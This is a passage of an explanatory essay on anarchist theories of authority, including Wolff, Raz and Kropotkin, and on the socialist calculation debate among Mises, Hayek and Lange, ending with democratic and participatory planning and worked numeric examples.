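Wolff allowed one exception, a unanimous direct democracy, in which every member votes on every law and a single vote can block it. People there obey only laws they have chosen themselves, though they may still dislike the results. If everyone agrees to settle disputes by compulsory arbitration, a member who later loses a case has a duty to accept the ruling. Wolff thought this could work for a while in a community with a strong shared ideal, such as some kibbutzim (Israeli collective farms), or among people who each gain more from cooperating than from leaving. But it breaks down as soon as members disagree about something important.

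Wolff thought ordinary democracy failed this test. People who vote against a law still have to obey it, and elected representatives rarely share all their voters' opinions. In his example, four issues with three, four, two and three possible answers allow 72 combinations of views, but voters usually choose among a handful of candidates. He proposed, mostly in earnest, that people vote on laws every Friday through a device attached to their televisions. That would remove the need for representatives, but the minority would still have to obey laws they voted against.

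### Objections to Wolff

Wolff's argument has the most trouble with promises. He admitted that citizens who promise to accept majority decisions are bound by that promise, and that the state then has a right to command them. His only objection was that making the promise gives up their autonomy, which he called "voluntary slavery". But this makes a legitimate state possible, even though he had compared the idea to a round square. And if people should never bind themselves in this way, much of ordinary cooperation becomes suspect. A baker who promises bread for a Saturday wedding can't decide again on Friday night whether to bake it. Anarchists need such promises as much as anyone, because free agreement depends on people keeping their agreements.

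The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known reply. He argued that one person has authority over others if they would act more closely on the reasons they already have by following that person's directives than by deciding alone. Suppose a driver wants to get home safely over a mountain pass, and an avalanche office has sensors on the slopes. If the driver judges the snow for himself every evening, he will sometimes be wrong. He does better to obey the closure sign even when the sky looks clear, so the office has authority over him on this matter. On one reading, he still uses his own judgement in deciding when to defer to the office.

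Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argues that even if Raz is right, the conflict remains, because one part of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Other critics think Raz's test gives authority to the wrong people. In the philosopher Thomas Christiano's example, a man who hates the Nazis agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. He can slow production most by following their orders, but it would be absurd to conclude that the Nazis therefore have a right to command him.

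Raz's reply also justifies less authority than planners need. It justifies authority case by case, for particular people and subjects, and Raz doubted that the state has all the authority it claims. A planning office would have authority over a baker's flour only if the baker did better by following the office than by using his own judgement. That depends on what the office knows, and market liberals think it would know too little.

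Other philosophers argue that a state may rule people without their consent when they need it to secure something morally urgent, such as peace or basic justice. A. John Simmons, who thinks only consent can create a duty to obey, replies that if a well-run state annexed its neighbour and governed the people there justly, few would say it had gained a right to rule them. His anarchism is more modest than Wolff's. He allows that a state could be legitimate if its people had agreed to it, but thinks existing states have rarely obtained such consent. An obvious difficulty with requiring consent is that some people might refuse a just state out of spite, or to enjoy its benefits without paying for them.

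Even if the argument from urgent needs succeeds, it does not justify planning everything. It might justify a government closing businesses in an epidemic, but it would not justify making people accept 54 units of steel and 36 of grain when they would prefer 45 of each.

Some anarchists also criticise Wolff. A review in the journal Social Anarchism objects that people depend on one another so closely that his independent, self-governing individual hardly exists. But philosophers have not agreed on an answer to the question he raised. George Klosko, who studies political obligation, writes that the dominant view may well be that people have no political obligations in the traditional sense, though many scholars dispute this.

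Raz's reply depends partly on what life without a state would be like. If people coordinated better without one, obeying it would not be the best way for them to act on their own reasons. Leipold (2016), in *Political Anarchism and Raz's Theory of Authority*, argues that Raz's account may work against anarchists who only deny the state's authority, but is vulnerable to those who claim to have a better alternative.

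### Railways, barges and lifeboats

Kropotkin claimed that people already used such an alternative every day without noticing, because newspapers and historians wrote mostly about governments. He gave examples from his own time in *Free Agreement*, a chapter of *The Conquest of Bread* (1892).

Kropotkin's main example was Europe's railway network of over 175,000 miles. A traveller could go from Madrid to St Petersburg, and a parcel could reach Turkey with only its destination written on it. About a hundred companies had built the lines piece by piece and then agreed on timetables and on running their carriages over one another's track. Their delegates met at congresses and went home "not with a law, but with the draft of a contract", which each company could accept or reject. He contrasted this with Tsar Nicholas I, who drew a straight line on a map between Moscow and St Petersburg and had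 the railway built along it, through deep ravines and at enormous cost. Kropotkin argued that if capitalists could cooperate without a European ministry of railways, so could railway workers who had taken over the lines.

Kropotkin himself raised the objection that large railway companies bullied small ones. His example was a German company that, with state support, made passengers from Berlin to Basel take a longer route. He blamed the state, which gave favoured companies land, monopolies and guarantees. He added that Britain had more than 110 companies that worked together well, while France had five or six large ones.

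Governments did more for the railways than this account allows. In 1890 nine governments signed a treaty on international rail freight that set up a permanent office in Bern, and by 1892 the Prussian state owned most of the main lines in Prussia. Each company ran its own trains by command, so the example shows agreement between organisations but not inside them. Timetables are also easy to agree on, since both companies gain when their trains meet at the border. Kropotkin admitted that free agreement works when people's interests "do not absolutely clash".

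Conflict was more likely on Dutch canals, because every boat owner wanted to go first. Kropotkin described how boatmen formed guilds, registered their boats and took turns in the order of registration. A boat could wait at the quay for only a set number of days, then had to leave even if it was empty. Joining was voluntary, and most boatmen joined. The guilds had no police, but a boatman who pushed ahead could lose his membership. This penalty must have worked best where the guild controlled most of the trade, and Kropotkin conceded that such a guild might become a monopoly.

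He admired the English lifeboat association most of all. Volunteers ran it in hundreds of local groups, and donations of up to £40,000 a year funded it. The crews chose the design of their boats, and when a rich man paid for a station, local fishermen and sailors chose the site. The central committee was mainly a "centre for correspondence", much like the letterbox that Bakunin's allies had wanted the General Council to become. In 1891 the association had 293 lifeboats and saved 601 sailors, bringing the total saved since its foundation to 32,671. When lifeboat crews drowned in 1886, hundreds of new volunteers came forward.

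Kropotkin didn't mention that the association took a government subsidy from 1854 to 1869, but it later did without one, so the omission doesn't damage his case much. The example's main limit is that everyone agrees drowning sailors need rescuing, and a volunteer who stays at home doesn't stop the others from going out. The example shows that people will do dangerous work for no pay, but not how they would choose between a lifeboat station and a hospital.

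### Colin Ward's squatters

The English writer Colin Ward looked for the same kind of cooperation in the twentieth century. In *Anarchy in Action* (1973) he argued that people with a common need will work out, by trial and error, an arrangement that fits their need better than one imposed on them.

One of Ward's cases began in 1946, when homeless families in Britain moved into empty army camps. By that autumn about 40,000 people were living in more than a thousand camps in England and Wales, where they set up committees and shared cooking and childcare. Ward quoted a report on a Lancashire camp that held two groups. The squatters who had moved in by themselves put up partitions, hung curtains and painted their huts. The council was doing the building work for families it had placed there later, and they mostly sat and waited for the workmen. Ward thought official help had taught the second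 group to be passive. The comparison is suggestive, but families bold enough to seize an army hut were probably more energetic to begin with.

He also described a health centre in Peckham, south London, which two doctors opened to local families in the 1930s. The staff gave no instructions on how to use the building. The children ran wild for months, and then people began organising their own activities. One of the founders said that he was the only person with authority there and had used it to stop anyone else from exercising any. This is a problem for Ward, because somebody with control over the building had to protect the members' freedom to run their own activities.

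Ward thought organisations should be voluntary, small and temporary, and should exist to do a particular job. A permanent body tends to look after its own survival. A national railway can't be small or temporary, so for larger tasks Ward relied on federation, as Kropotkin had.

### How a federation decides

Suppose five towns want to run a shared railway line. Each town holds an assembly, which sends a delegate with a mandate, such as to accept up to ten evening trains and pay no more than a fifth of the cost of repairs. The delegates meet, compare their mandates and write a draft. Each assembly then accepts the draft, rejects it or asks for changes. If a delegate agrees to twelve evening trains, the town can recall that person and send someone else, and it isn't bound to accept the extra trains. A town that still dislikes the final draft can stay out of the federation, but it then loses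 the through trains.

Members of parliament differ from such delegates mainly in that they can vote as they like until the next election. Wolff's argument supports the delegates, because he thought that people remain autonomous when an agent votes exactly as they have instructed. But he also saw that when new questions come up between meetings, the agent must either guess or go home and ask.

Consulting every town takes time, and agreement gets harder to reach as the federation grows. Suppose each town has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given draft, independently of the others. All five towns will accept it about 59 per cent of the time. With twenty towns the chance is about 12 per cent, and with a hundred it is about one in 38,000. Real delegates do better because they change the draft until most towns like it, as the railway companies did. Still, a federation that needs every town's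 agreement will find it easier to leave things as they are than to change them.

For this reason many anarchists accept majority votes on practical matters. The Italian anarchist Errico Malatesta wrote that people who live and work together must often let the minority give way, since a railway can't run on two timetables at once. He wanted the minority to give way voluntarily and the majority to make concessions too. Saint-Imier's rule that a congress may not impose its decisions still holds, because a group that can't accept the result may leave.

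The right to leave protects a group only if leaving ends the harm. A town that quits the railway federation loses some train service. But if four towns upstream decide to dam a river, the fifth can leave the federation and will still have less water. It needs a way to stop the other four or make them compensate it, and an anarchist has to explain how it could do that without anything like a court. Engels thought such cases were normal in modern industry and made authority unavoidable.

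### Planning from below

Anarchists can oppose rule from above and still support planning. Diego Abad de Santillán, a leading writer in the Spanish anarchist movement, published a plan for a whole country in 1936, a few months before the civil war. In *El organismo económico de la revolución* (published in English as *After the Revolution*), he rejected the older anarchist hope that each village could meet its own needs. He thought modern industry had made economic localism obsolete.

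In Abad de Santillán's scheme, the workers in each factory or farm elect a council and can recall its members. Councils in the same line of work join together, so that bakers and millers belong to a council for food and builders to one for housing. A local economic council links the industries of each town, and regional councils link the towns. At the top, a Federal Council of the Economy collects statistics for the whole country, so that regions with a surplus can supply regions with a shortage. Neurath's central office would have gathered much the same figures, but Abad de Santillán wanted the federal council to follow the decisions of regional and national assemblies, and he called it "a liaison corps and nothing else".

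Abad de Santillán's quarrel with central planners was therefore over who commands. If a steelworks rejected its share of the plan, a liaison corps could only explain the shortage and ask again. A corps that could cut off the steelworks' coal would begin to look like Gosplan, even if its members were elected. In December 1936 he himself became economics minister of Catalonia's regional government, which anarchists had joined to fight the war.

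### Anarchists who keep the market

Some anarchists think that planning from below still gives committees too much power. In the late nineteenth century the American Benjamin Tucker, who called himself a socialist, wanted free competition without a state. He blamed rent, interest and high profits on privileges that governments protect, such as patents, bank charters and titles to unused land. He expected competition to reduce all three once those privileges were gone.

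Rothbard shared Tucker's hostility to the state but thought rent, interest and profit were legitimate. In *For a New Liberty* (1973) he started from the claim that people own their bodies. He argued that they can also own any unclaimed land or material they are the first to work on, and may sell it or give it away, so taxation is theft. He wanted competing companies to provide even police and courts, with customers paying for protection as they pay for insurance. He also applied Mises's calculation problem to policing, arguing that a government can't know how much to spend on a service that isn't sold at a price.

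Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), argued that a system of competing protection companies would not last. People would choose the company that could win disputes with the others, so one company would dominate each area and become a minimal state.

Kropotkin and Rothbard both opposed state planning, but they disagreed about whether a factory's private owner may give orders. Rothbard thought the owner may, because the workers have agreed to the job and can quit. Kropotkin thought that workers who own no land or tools must take orders from some owner to eat, so he did not count their consent as free.

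## The market-liberal case: prices and dispersed knowledge

Rothbard learned about the calculation problem from Ludwig von Mises, whose seminar he attended in New York. Mises had described it in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), published a year after Neurath's planning office in Bavaria collapsed. Socialist parties had recently won power in several countries, and Mises complained that socialists described a future in which roast pigeons fly into people's mouths, without explaining how.

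### Two designs for a bridge

Mises accepted that planners could hand out coupons for food, clothes and cinema tickets, and learn what people wanted more of from how they swapped them. A cigar, for example, might come to trade for five cigarettes. He also accepted that planners could decide the country would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil, since that depends only on people's wishes. He thought the trouble began when they had to choose how to produce the wine.

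Suppose a town wants a bridge, and its engineers offer two designs that will carry the same traffic for the same number of years. Timber costs £200 a cubic metre and labour £20 an hour.

| | Timber bridge | Steel bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 100 cubic metres | 20 tonnes |
| Labour | 2,000 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Cost if steel is £1,000 a tonne | £60,000 | £50,000 |
| Cost if steel is £2,000 a tonne | £60,000 | £70,000 |

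Neither design uses less of everything, so the engineers can't say which is more economical, but the treasurer can once she knows the price of steel. A price of £2,000 means that other buyers, such as shipyards, will pay about that much for a tonne. If the town builds in steel, it takes 20 tonnes away from them. Without prices, the treasurer would have to find out what the shipyards would do with the steel, what other sawmill customers would do with the timber, and so on through the economy.

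Mises's example was a new railway. It saves fuel and labour in moving goods, but building it uses iron, coal and labour. Without a common unit, nobody can subtract the resources used from those saved.

Some socialists proposed hours of labour as the unit of economic calculation. Mises imagined two products, P and Q, that each take 10 hours. For P, workers spend 8 hours and use 2 units of a raw material that takes an hour a unit to extract. For Q, they spend 9 hours and use 1 unit. P uses twice as much of the material, which matters if the material is scarce, but the two products are still equal when measured in hours. Proudhon's producers would have the same problem if they traded strictly hour for hour.

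Mises also considered letting state industries charge one another, so that a coal syndicate would sell to an iron syndicate. He replied that they could form a real price only if each owned its own equipment, and that this would be "workers' capitalism and syndicalism" instead of socialism. He mostly asserted this, but later in the essay he gives his best reason, which is that a manager without property can bear only moral responsibility for a loss. If one owner holds both syndicates, a bad bargain for one is a gain for the other, and the owner is no poorer.

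Kantorovich's shadow prices show that Mises claimed too much, at least for a planner who has a stated goal and complete data. Mises himself allowed that an unchanging economy could do without calculation. His admirers still disagree about how strongly to put his claim. Joseph Salerno, in a postscript to a modern edition of the essay, insists that Mises meant "impossible" literally. Hayek took a position in 1935 that is easier to defend, writing that it would be wrong to call the newer socialist schemes impossible in an absolute sense, though he saw no way past the obstacles.

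### Lange's planning board

Lange, a socialist then teaching in the United States, agreed with Mises that planners need prices. He joked that a future planning board should put up a statue of Mises for making socialists face the problem. But in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), he denied that prices must come from trade between owners. He argued that managers need numbers that they can't change themselves and that show how much of one thing they must give up to get another, and that a planning board can publish such numbers.

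In Lange's scheme, people choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like, and markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The state owns the larger industries. The planning board publishes prices for steel, machines and other means of production. Managers must use the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost and expand output until their marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the price.

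Suppose the board starts by pricing steel at £1,000 a tonne. The mills can make their first tonnes for about £400 each, but every extra thousand tonnes raises the cost of the next tonne by £10, because they have to bring older furnaces into use. At 60,000 tonnes, the next tonne costs £1,000, so the managers stop there. Steel users, who also treat the price as fixed, order 80,000 tonnes. The board sees that 20,000 tonnes of orders have gone unfilled and raises the price.

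| Price per tonne | Mills produce | Users order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 60,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes | 20,000 short |
| £1,200 | 80,000 tonnes | 68,000 tonnes | 12,000 left over |
| £1,125 | 72,500 tonnes | 72,500 tonnes | Supply matches orders |

£1,200 is too high, so the board lowers the price a little. At £1,125 the market clears, and the town still builds its bridge in steel, for £52,500. The board has found this price by counting unfilled orders and unsold stock, without asking how the mills make steel or why anyone wants it. Lange thought competitive markets found their prices by the same trial and error. His board could begin with the prices it inherited, so it would mostly make small corrections.

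The Warsaw economist Jacek Kochanowicz, in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, names two advantages that Lange claimed for socialism over a real market. Incomes could be more equal, since nobody would receive income from capital. The state could also plan long-term investment better, because it would not follow short-lived changes of opinion about the future.

### What the person on the spot knows

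Hayek argued in his 1945 essay that nobody ever has all the facts needed to find the best use of resources. If someone did have them, including what everyone prefers and what means are available, the problem would be a matter of logic.

Hayek was thinking mainly of knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", rather than scientific knowledge. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, an estate agent who knows which houses are free this week, and anyone who knows of a machine standing idle. Such facts may be worth a lot of money but become worthless within a month. Hayek argued that they can't enter statistics, because adding things up requires a statistician to treat unlike things as the same. A figure for the country's stock of steel, for example, doesn't show that some of it is rusty and some is far from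 where it is needed.

He also thought planners underrated the importance of change. A country's total output may look steady from year to year, but it stays steady because people keep adjusting, as when one supplier steps in when another fails to deliver.

From this he concluded that the person on the spot should decide. But that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek used tin to explain how little. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery that knows nothing of the cause sees the higher price and puts some of its fruit in glass jars. The extra demand for jars raises their price, so other users of glass economise too. People who sell substitutes for tin, and substitutes for those substitutes, produce more. Tens of thousands of people adjust in these ways, though perhaps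 only a handful know why tin became scarcer.

But the cannery sometimes does better if it knows the cause. Before buying glass-filling machines that will last twenty years, it wants to know whether the mine will reopen in the spring. Companies pay analysts to find out such things. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything traders knew, nobody could earn anything by doing research, so nobody would pay for it. Hayek made the weaker claim that people who follow prices "move in the right direction".

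### Knowing more than one can say

The shipper could telephone a planning office to report the empty space in a ship's hold, but other knowledge is harder to pass on. A baker may feel that a dough needs ten more minutes without being able to say how she knows. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. His best-known example was riding a bicycle. A physicist can write a formula for how sharply a cyclist must turn at a given speed and angle to stay upright, but cyclists don't know it, and learning it would not keep a beginner from falling off.

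Hayek's 1945 essay does not use the word "tacit". Later economists in his tradition, such as Don Lavoie in the 1980s, combined his argument with Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. This strengthens the case against planning, because a better telephone or a faster computer would help with the shipper's facts but not obviously with the baker's tacit knowledge.

However, tacit knowledge is a smaller problem for planning than some critics of planning suppose. A planner who sends flour to the bakery does not need the baker's feel for dough, only a fair idea of how many loaves she can make. The planner has trouble when the oven breaks or the flour is poor, because the right response then depends on what the baker could do instead. Prices do not convey the baker's skill either. Markets use it by letting her bake as she thinks best and letting customers judge the bread. An anarchist bakery or one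 of Lange's state bakeries could do the same.

### How much of this applies to Lange

Hayek's 1945 argument works best against an office that tries to collect every production method and calculate the whole plan. Lange's board doesn't collect production methods, and it leaves each mill manager free to use what she knows about her furnaces. Hayek had already answered Lange more directly in 1940, in an essay later reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order* (1948).

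He complained there that the board would always be late. In the steel example, users go without 20,000 tonnes until the next price list, and a hospital that badly needs a few girders can't offer more to get them. Lange never made clear how long a price would last. Hayek compared the system to an army in which every soldier waits for orders on how far to move. But private firms don't change their prices constantly either. When the economist Alan Blinder and his colleagues surveyed American companies in the early 1990s, about half reported changing a typical price no more than once a year. This weakens the point about speed, although a private firm can change its price as soon as a rival undercuts it.

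The board's prices would also be too coarse. It could not set a separate price for every quality of steel in every town, so it would price whole categories. If a flood cut off one valley, the price of steel there would stay the same, so nobody would have a reason to bring some in by a longer and more expensive road.

The town's bridge raises a different difficulty. The board adjusts prices by looking for shortages and surpluses, but a one-off bridge leaves no unsold stock to count. Hayek noted that builders and heavy industry make much of their output to order, including ships, most buildings and many machines. The board would have to examine each estimate itself, which would take far too long, or approve them all as a formality.

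Lange's rules also assume that managers know the lowest cost of producing something. Hayek replied that people have to discover it, sometimes almost from day to day, and that the discoverer is often an outsider. In a market, someone with a cheaper way to build bridges can offer a lower price and win customers. Under Lange's system, she must convince the board before she has built anything to prove her point. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014), from the same Austrian tradition as Mises, makes the more radical claim that the information that coordinates an economy does not exist until people who are free to own and trade create it.

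Hayek's hardest question for planners was how they would allocate investment. If a planning board lends money for a new steel mill to managers with no capital of their own, the board bears the risk, so it must check their calculations and in effect plan the mill itself. Managers also know that officials will judge their failures afterwards, so they do best by making decisions they can justify on paper, even when a riskier choice would probably turn out better.

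*Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* (Kowalik 1987) reports that Lange promised to reply in the autumn of 1940 but didn't do so for a quarter of a century. In 1945 he declined to revise his book because his views had moved so far from it. Kowalik thinks he had come to prefer a mixed economy of public and private firms with a full market. Econlib describes his views on socialism as changing back and forth throughout his life, so this shift shouldn't be read as a simple surrender.

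Lange's late reply, *The Computer and the Market*, came out in 1967, after his death. Besides pointing to computers, Lange argued that current prices are a poor guide to large investments under any system, because the investments themselves change supply and demand. There was no demand for television sets, for example, before there was a television industry. This is a fair objection to the view that prices settle such decisions. But private investors who disagree about the future can each risk their own money on their own forecast, while a single planning board commits everybody to one. Some later market socialists therefore proposed replacing the board with several competing public banks. That would meet part of Hayek's objection, though the people making the loans would still not be risking their own money.

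### Waterfalls, waterworks and firms

Mises admitted that prices omit some things people care about. For example, someone planning a waterworks that might spoil a waterfall can include the lost tourists in his calculation, but not the waterfall's beauty to the people who live beside it. Mises saw no great difficulty in this. He wrote that people can weigh beauty, health and honour directly, and more easily than if they first turned them into money.

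This brings him closer to Neurath, though neither man would have liked the comparison. A town council that weighs keeping a waterfall against getting cheap water is making, on a small scale, the kind of judgment Neurath wanted a parliament to make about a whole plan. Mises's best reply would be that the council faces only one such choice and can look up the price of everything else.

Mises's argument doesn't rule out limited public plans. A city can run its own waterworks and keep sensible accounts, because it buys pipes and hires plumbers at market prices. Mises said as much about the state enterprises of his day, although he thought them sluggish and dependent on ideas from private firms. He also admitted that his argument would not deter people who wanted socialism on ethical grounds and were willing to be poorer for it.

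Firms plan internally too, with the help of market prices. Mises said these prices let each branch of a large company work out its own profit or loss. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms plan at all if markets work so well. He answered that finding out prices and negotiating contracts has costs, so it is often cheaper to hire someone and tell them what to do. In his account a firm keeps growing until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result from someone else.

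### Prices depend on law

An owner can sell only what the law or other enforced rules let her keep from other people. When those rules change, prices change, even if the mines and furnaces stay the same. If people living near a steel mill can sue over its smoke, steel becomes more expensive. If the price rose above £1,500 a tonne, the town would switch to a timber bridge.

Some prices exist only because of legislation. Since 2005, power stations in the European Union have had to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In 2007 the price of a permit fell almost to zero because governments had issued too many. Power companies were reacting sensibly to a price that carried hardly any information about the damage their emissions caused.

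From 1931 the governments of the main producing countries ran an international scheme that limited output of tin, the commodity in Hayek's example, to keep the price up. A cannery in the 1930s would have economised on tin just as Hayek described, but some of the scarcity came from quotas.

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that the law shapes wages and prices in general, because it decides what each party may withhold from the other. A worker with no land, for example, must accept a lower wage than one who can grow his own food, a point Kropotkin would have accepted.

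A society that relies on prices has therefore already made some collective choices about who may own what and who pays for damage. Hayek accepted this and wanted the state to make those rules well. But making rules under which buyers and sellers agree on prices is a much smaller task than setting every price. Hale's point doesn't show that planners could manage without prices.

Anarchists who want markets without a state face a puzzle about prices. Rothbard expected private courts to protect property much as it stands, while Tucker expected many large fortunes to disappear once governments stopped protecting them. Prices in their two societies would be very different, and each man would have thought his own society's prices were the true ones.

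### Communism without a state

Mises was criticising state socialism, but his argument doesn't depend on police or orders. He considered it secondary how the community organised its decision-making body. If nobody sells steel, a federation of free communes will find it as hard as a ministry to choose between the two bridges. Kropotkin's example of the railway companies doesn't answer this, because they charged fares and paid for their coal. The argument mostly doesn't apply to Proudhon's and Tucker's producers, because they own what they make and trade it. By Mises's own account, worker-owned firms that buy and sell can form real prices.

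Kropotkin himself wanted communism. In *The Conquest of Bread* he proposed that people should take freely whatever the community has in abundance and share out equally whatever is scarce, with children, the old and the sick coming first. This could work for bread or water, but it doesn't help much with steel, which people want only for making other things. Fairness between people can't settle whether a tonne of steel should go into a bridge or a tractor.

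Modern anarchist communists have more detailed answers. *An Anarchist FAQ*, a long online handbook, says that Mises wrongly assumed a single centre had to do the calculating. Workplaces could deal with one another directly and publish a scarcity index for each product, which would rise when requests exceeded supply. The town would weigh the index for steel alongside the hours of work, the pollution and anything else its residents cared about.

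This would give people much of the information they get from a price. To choose between the bridges, however, the town has to know how many cubic metres of timber a tonne of steel is worth. If it can work that out from the two indexes, they are effectively prices, and the main difference is that nobody has to pay. A market liberal will ask why the town should take a high index seriously when it sincerely believes its bridge matters more than other people's ships. Anarchists can answer that the steelworkers are free to refuse a wasteful request, but the steelworkers must then decide for themselves whether the bridge or the ships matter more, based only on what the customers tell them.

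Robin Cox, a British socialist who favours a society without money or a state, relies on stock control. Warehouses would reorder as their shelves emptied, as supermarkets do, and producers would economise most on whichever input was scarcest relative to demand. Cox took this rule from the nineteenth-century chemist Justus von Liebig, who observed that the scarcest nutrient limits how well a crop grows. If steel is short and timber plentiful, the rule correctly leads the town to build a timber bridge. If both are short, or if steel is very short but the timber design takes far more labour, the rule gives no clear answer. Such choices are ordinary in a modern economy, and Mises had them in mind.

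His objection therefore does more harm to anarchist communism than to Lange's scheme, which keeps prices. The objection matters less in a small community. Mises allowed that a household can manage without money, because one person can follow the work from start to finish. A village with a few workshops might manage nearly as well, but it would have trouble making its own steel.

### Carson on the corporation

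Mises's argument can also count against big business. In 1962 Rothbard asked what would happen if one company grew until it owned everything. With no outside market to price its machines and materials, it could no more work out its costs than a socialist state could. He thought the problem began much earlier, as soon as a company made something for itself that nobody else sold. If a carmaker builds a gearbox that fits only its own cars, its managers can assign it any price, and that price determines whether the gearbox division looks profitable. Rothbard expected companies that grew too large to do badly in a free market.

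Kevin Carson, an American anarchist in Tucker's tradition, argues that actual markets often fail to limit the size of firms. In *Economic Calculation in the Corporate Commonwealth* (2007) and the book *Organization Theory* (2008), he describes large corporations as centrally planned organisations that governments keep in business. Public roads and airports lower the cost of shipping goods over long distances, which favours a few giant factories over many local ones. Patents keep out smaller competitors, and regulations often cost a small firm more per sale than a large one. He thinks this protection lets companies grow far beyond Coase's limit.

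Carson also applies Hayek's argument inside the factory. Machine operators know which parts jam and which rules waste time, but managers several levels above them make the decisions. The operators have little reason to speak up, because the owners keep most of the savings from an improvement, and someone may lose a job because of it. Managers then hear mainly what their subordinates think they want to hear. Kantorovich worried about a similar problem when he asked how to get honest figures from Soviet factories. Carson's remedy is for workers to own and run smaller firms that trade with one another, so that the people with the knowledge make the decisions and bear the results.

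A defender of large companies can point out that these firms still buy most of their inputs at outside prices and can compare a division with independent suppliers or sell it. Shareholders can also sell their shares when managers do badly. Gosplan had nothing like these checks. Some products, such as aircraft, are also hard to build in small workshops, with or without subsidies. Carson's examples show that governments help large firms, but not how large those firms would be without the help.

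## The case for democratic planning

Hayek argued that no planner could collect certain scattered facts, including people's goals. Advocates of democratic planning reply that many of these goals don't exist before planning begins, because people work out what they want partly by planning together.

Suppose a district asks for a bigger clinic. At a meeting, the nurses explain that half of all visits are for repeat prescriptions, which a pharmacist could handle. An old man says he misses appointments because the last bus leaves at four. The residents may go home wanting longer pharmacy hours and an evening bus, and no longer care much about a bigger clinic. A survey before the meeting could not have found these goals, because the residents had not formed them yet.

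### Dewey's continuous planning

In 1939 the American philosopher John Dewey distinguished a planned society, which follows "fixed blueprints imposed from above" and needs force to keep people in line, from a "continuously planning society", which relies on wide cooperation and changes its plans as it learns (quoted in Narayan 2016, *John Dewey*). He had the communist and fascist states in mind when he described the first kind. Two years earlier, he had gone to Mexico to chair an inquiry into the Soviet state's charges against Leon Trotsky.

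Dewey wanted people to treat a policy as scientists treat a hypothesis. A town might run free buses for a year, count the passengers, ask shopkeepers what changed, and then keep, alter or drop the scheme. Opponents would see the same evidence, and each side would expect to learn something from the other. He thought most people had little chance to learn this habit because others made the decisions for them, at work and elsewhere, and that their experience was so narrow they did not notice the restriction. He therefore wanted public ownership of the main industries, redistributive taxes, and more democracy in the workplace.

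Bazzoli and Dutraive's *Economic Issues in John Dewey's Social Philosophy* traces the underlying view to lectures Dewey gave around 1900. He argued in them that people become individuals through the groups they belong to, such as families and workplaces, and can then change those groups. If he was right, what a person wants on a given day is a poor basis for any fixed plan.

A market liberal can accept all this and say that people find out what they want by shopping, changing jobs and starting businesses. The comparison with science is also incomplete, because doctors who test a drug agree that recovery is good, but a trial of free buses can't show whether the extra journeys matter more than a swimming pool. Plans are also harder to revise once something large has been built, since a town can cancel a bus service in a week but can't remove a dam that quickly. Dewey admitted that he might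 be exaggerating the power of cooperation, and claimed only that it was "worth a trial".

### Wootton's reply to Hayek

The British social scientist Barbara Wootton wrote *Freedom under Planning* (1945) as an answer to Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, which argued that a plan requires far more agreement than a free society has, so planners end up imposing their own values. Wootton replied that people can agree on enough priorities without agreeing on everything. Voters who disagree about religion and pub opening hours may all want work for everyone and houses for bombed-out families. A government can plan for those things without settling the other disagreements.

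Her reply depends on treating planning as a matter of degree. Hebenton and O'Neill (2024), in *Freedom, State, and Market*, quote her remark that "every economy in the world is a mixture of plan and no-plan". They also highlight her best answer to the market liberal, that people can't pursue some goals as customers. A theatregoer can buy a ticket for the play she prefers, but "no one can buy full employment, however much he wants it". The same goes for reducing inequality.

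Wootton considered freedoms one at a time. Someone who must accept the first job on offer is legally free to choose an occupation but has little real choice, and she thought planning for full employment would provide that choice. She also thought consumers need a good range of things to choose from, but don't need production to match their wishes exactly, which happens only in economic models.

But it is easier to agree on a list of priorities than on amounts. If a country has bricks for 10,000 houses or 200 schools, voters who want both still have to decide how many of each to build. Voters in 1945 had also just come through a war, which gave them more aims in common than most electorates have. The Harvard Crimson's *The Bookshelf*, a review of the book, points out another conflict, which is that planning production means planning wages, and unions want to bargain over those. If the plan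 needs 20,000 more bricklayers and the dockers win a large rise, some builders will leave for the docks.

Wootton did not think voting alone would keep planners in check. She wanted to disperse power to localities and end the division of schools by class, so that people would stop regarding others as their betters. She wrote that citizens of a wisely planned society would be the least likely to fall victim to planning's dangers, and that the reverse also held. She recognised that this circle could be virtuous or vicious, and she left others to work out the step-by-step machinery.

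### Albert and Hahnel's rounds of proposals

The American activist Michael Albert and the economist Robin Hahnel designed such machinery in 1991 and called it participatory economics. Nobody owns a workplace. Everyone belongs to a workers' council at work and a consumers' council at home, and the councils join in federations. They draw up a yearly plan as follows:

1. A facilitation board publishes an indicative price for every good, kind of labour and pollutant. This is a provisional estimate of what each one costs society.
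2. Consumers' councils say what their members would like, and workers' councils say what they would make and what they would use up.
3. The board adds up the requests and offers and adjusts its prices by trial and error, as Lange's board would.
4. Councils revise their proposals at the new prices, and they vote down proposals from other councils that would cost society more than they give it.
5. The rounds continue until the offers cover the requests.

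Suppose a workshop offers to make 1,000 chairs with 50 cubic metres of timber and 2,000 hours of labour at £20 an hour. In the first round the board prices a chair at £60 and timber at £200 a cubic metre. At those prices, people want more timber than the foresters offer and fewer chairs than the workshops offer. So the board raises the price of timber to £260 and lowers the price of a chair to £55.

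| | First round | Second round | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the chairs | £60,000 | £55,000 | £55,000 |
| Timber | £10,000 | £13,000 | £10,400 |
| Labour | £40,000 | £40,000 | £36,000 |
| Fumes from the varnish | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Value divided by cost | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

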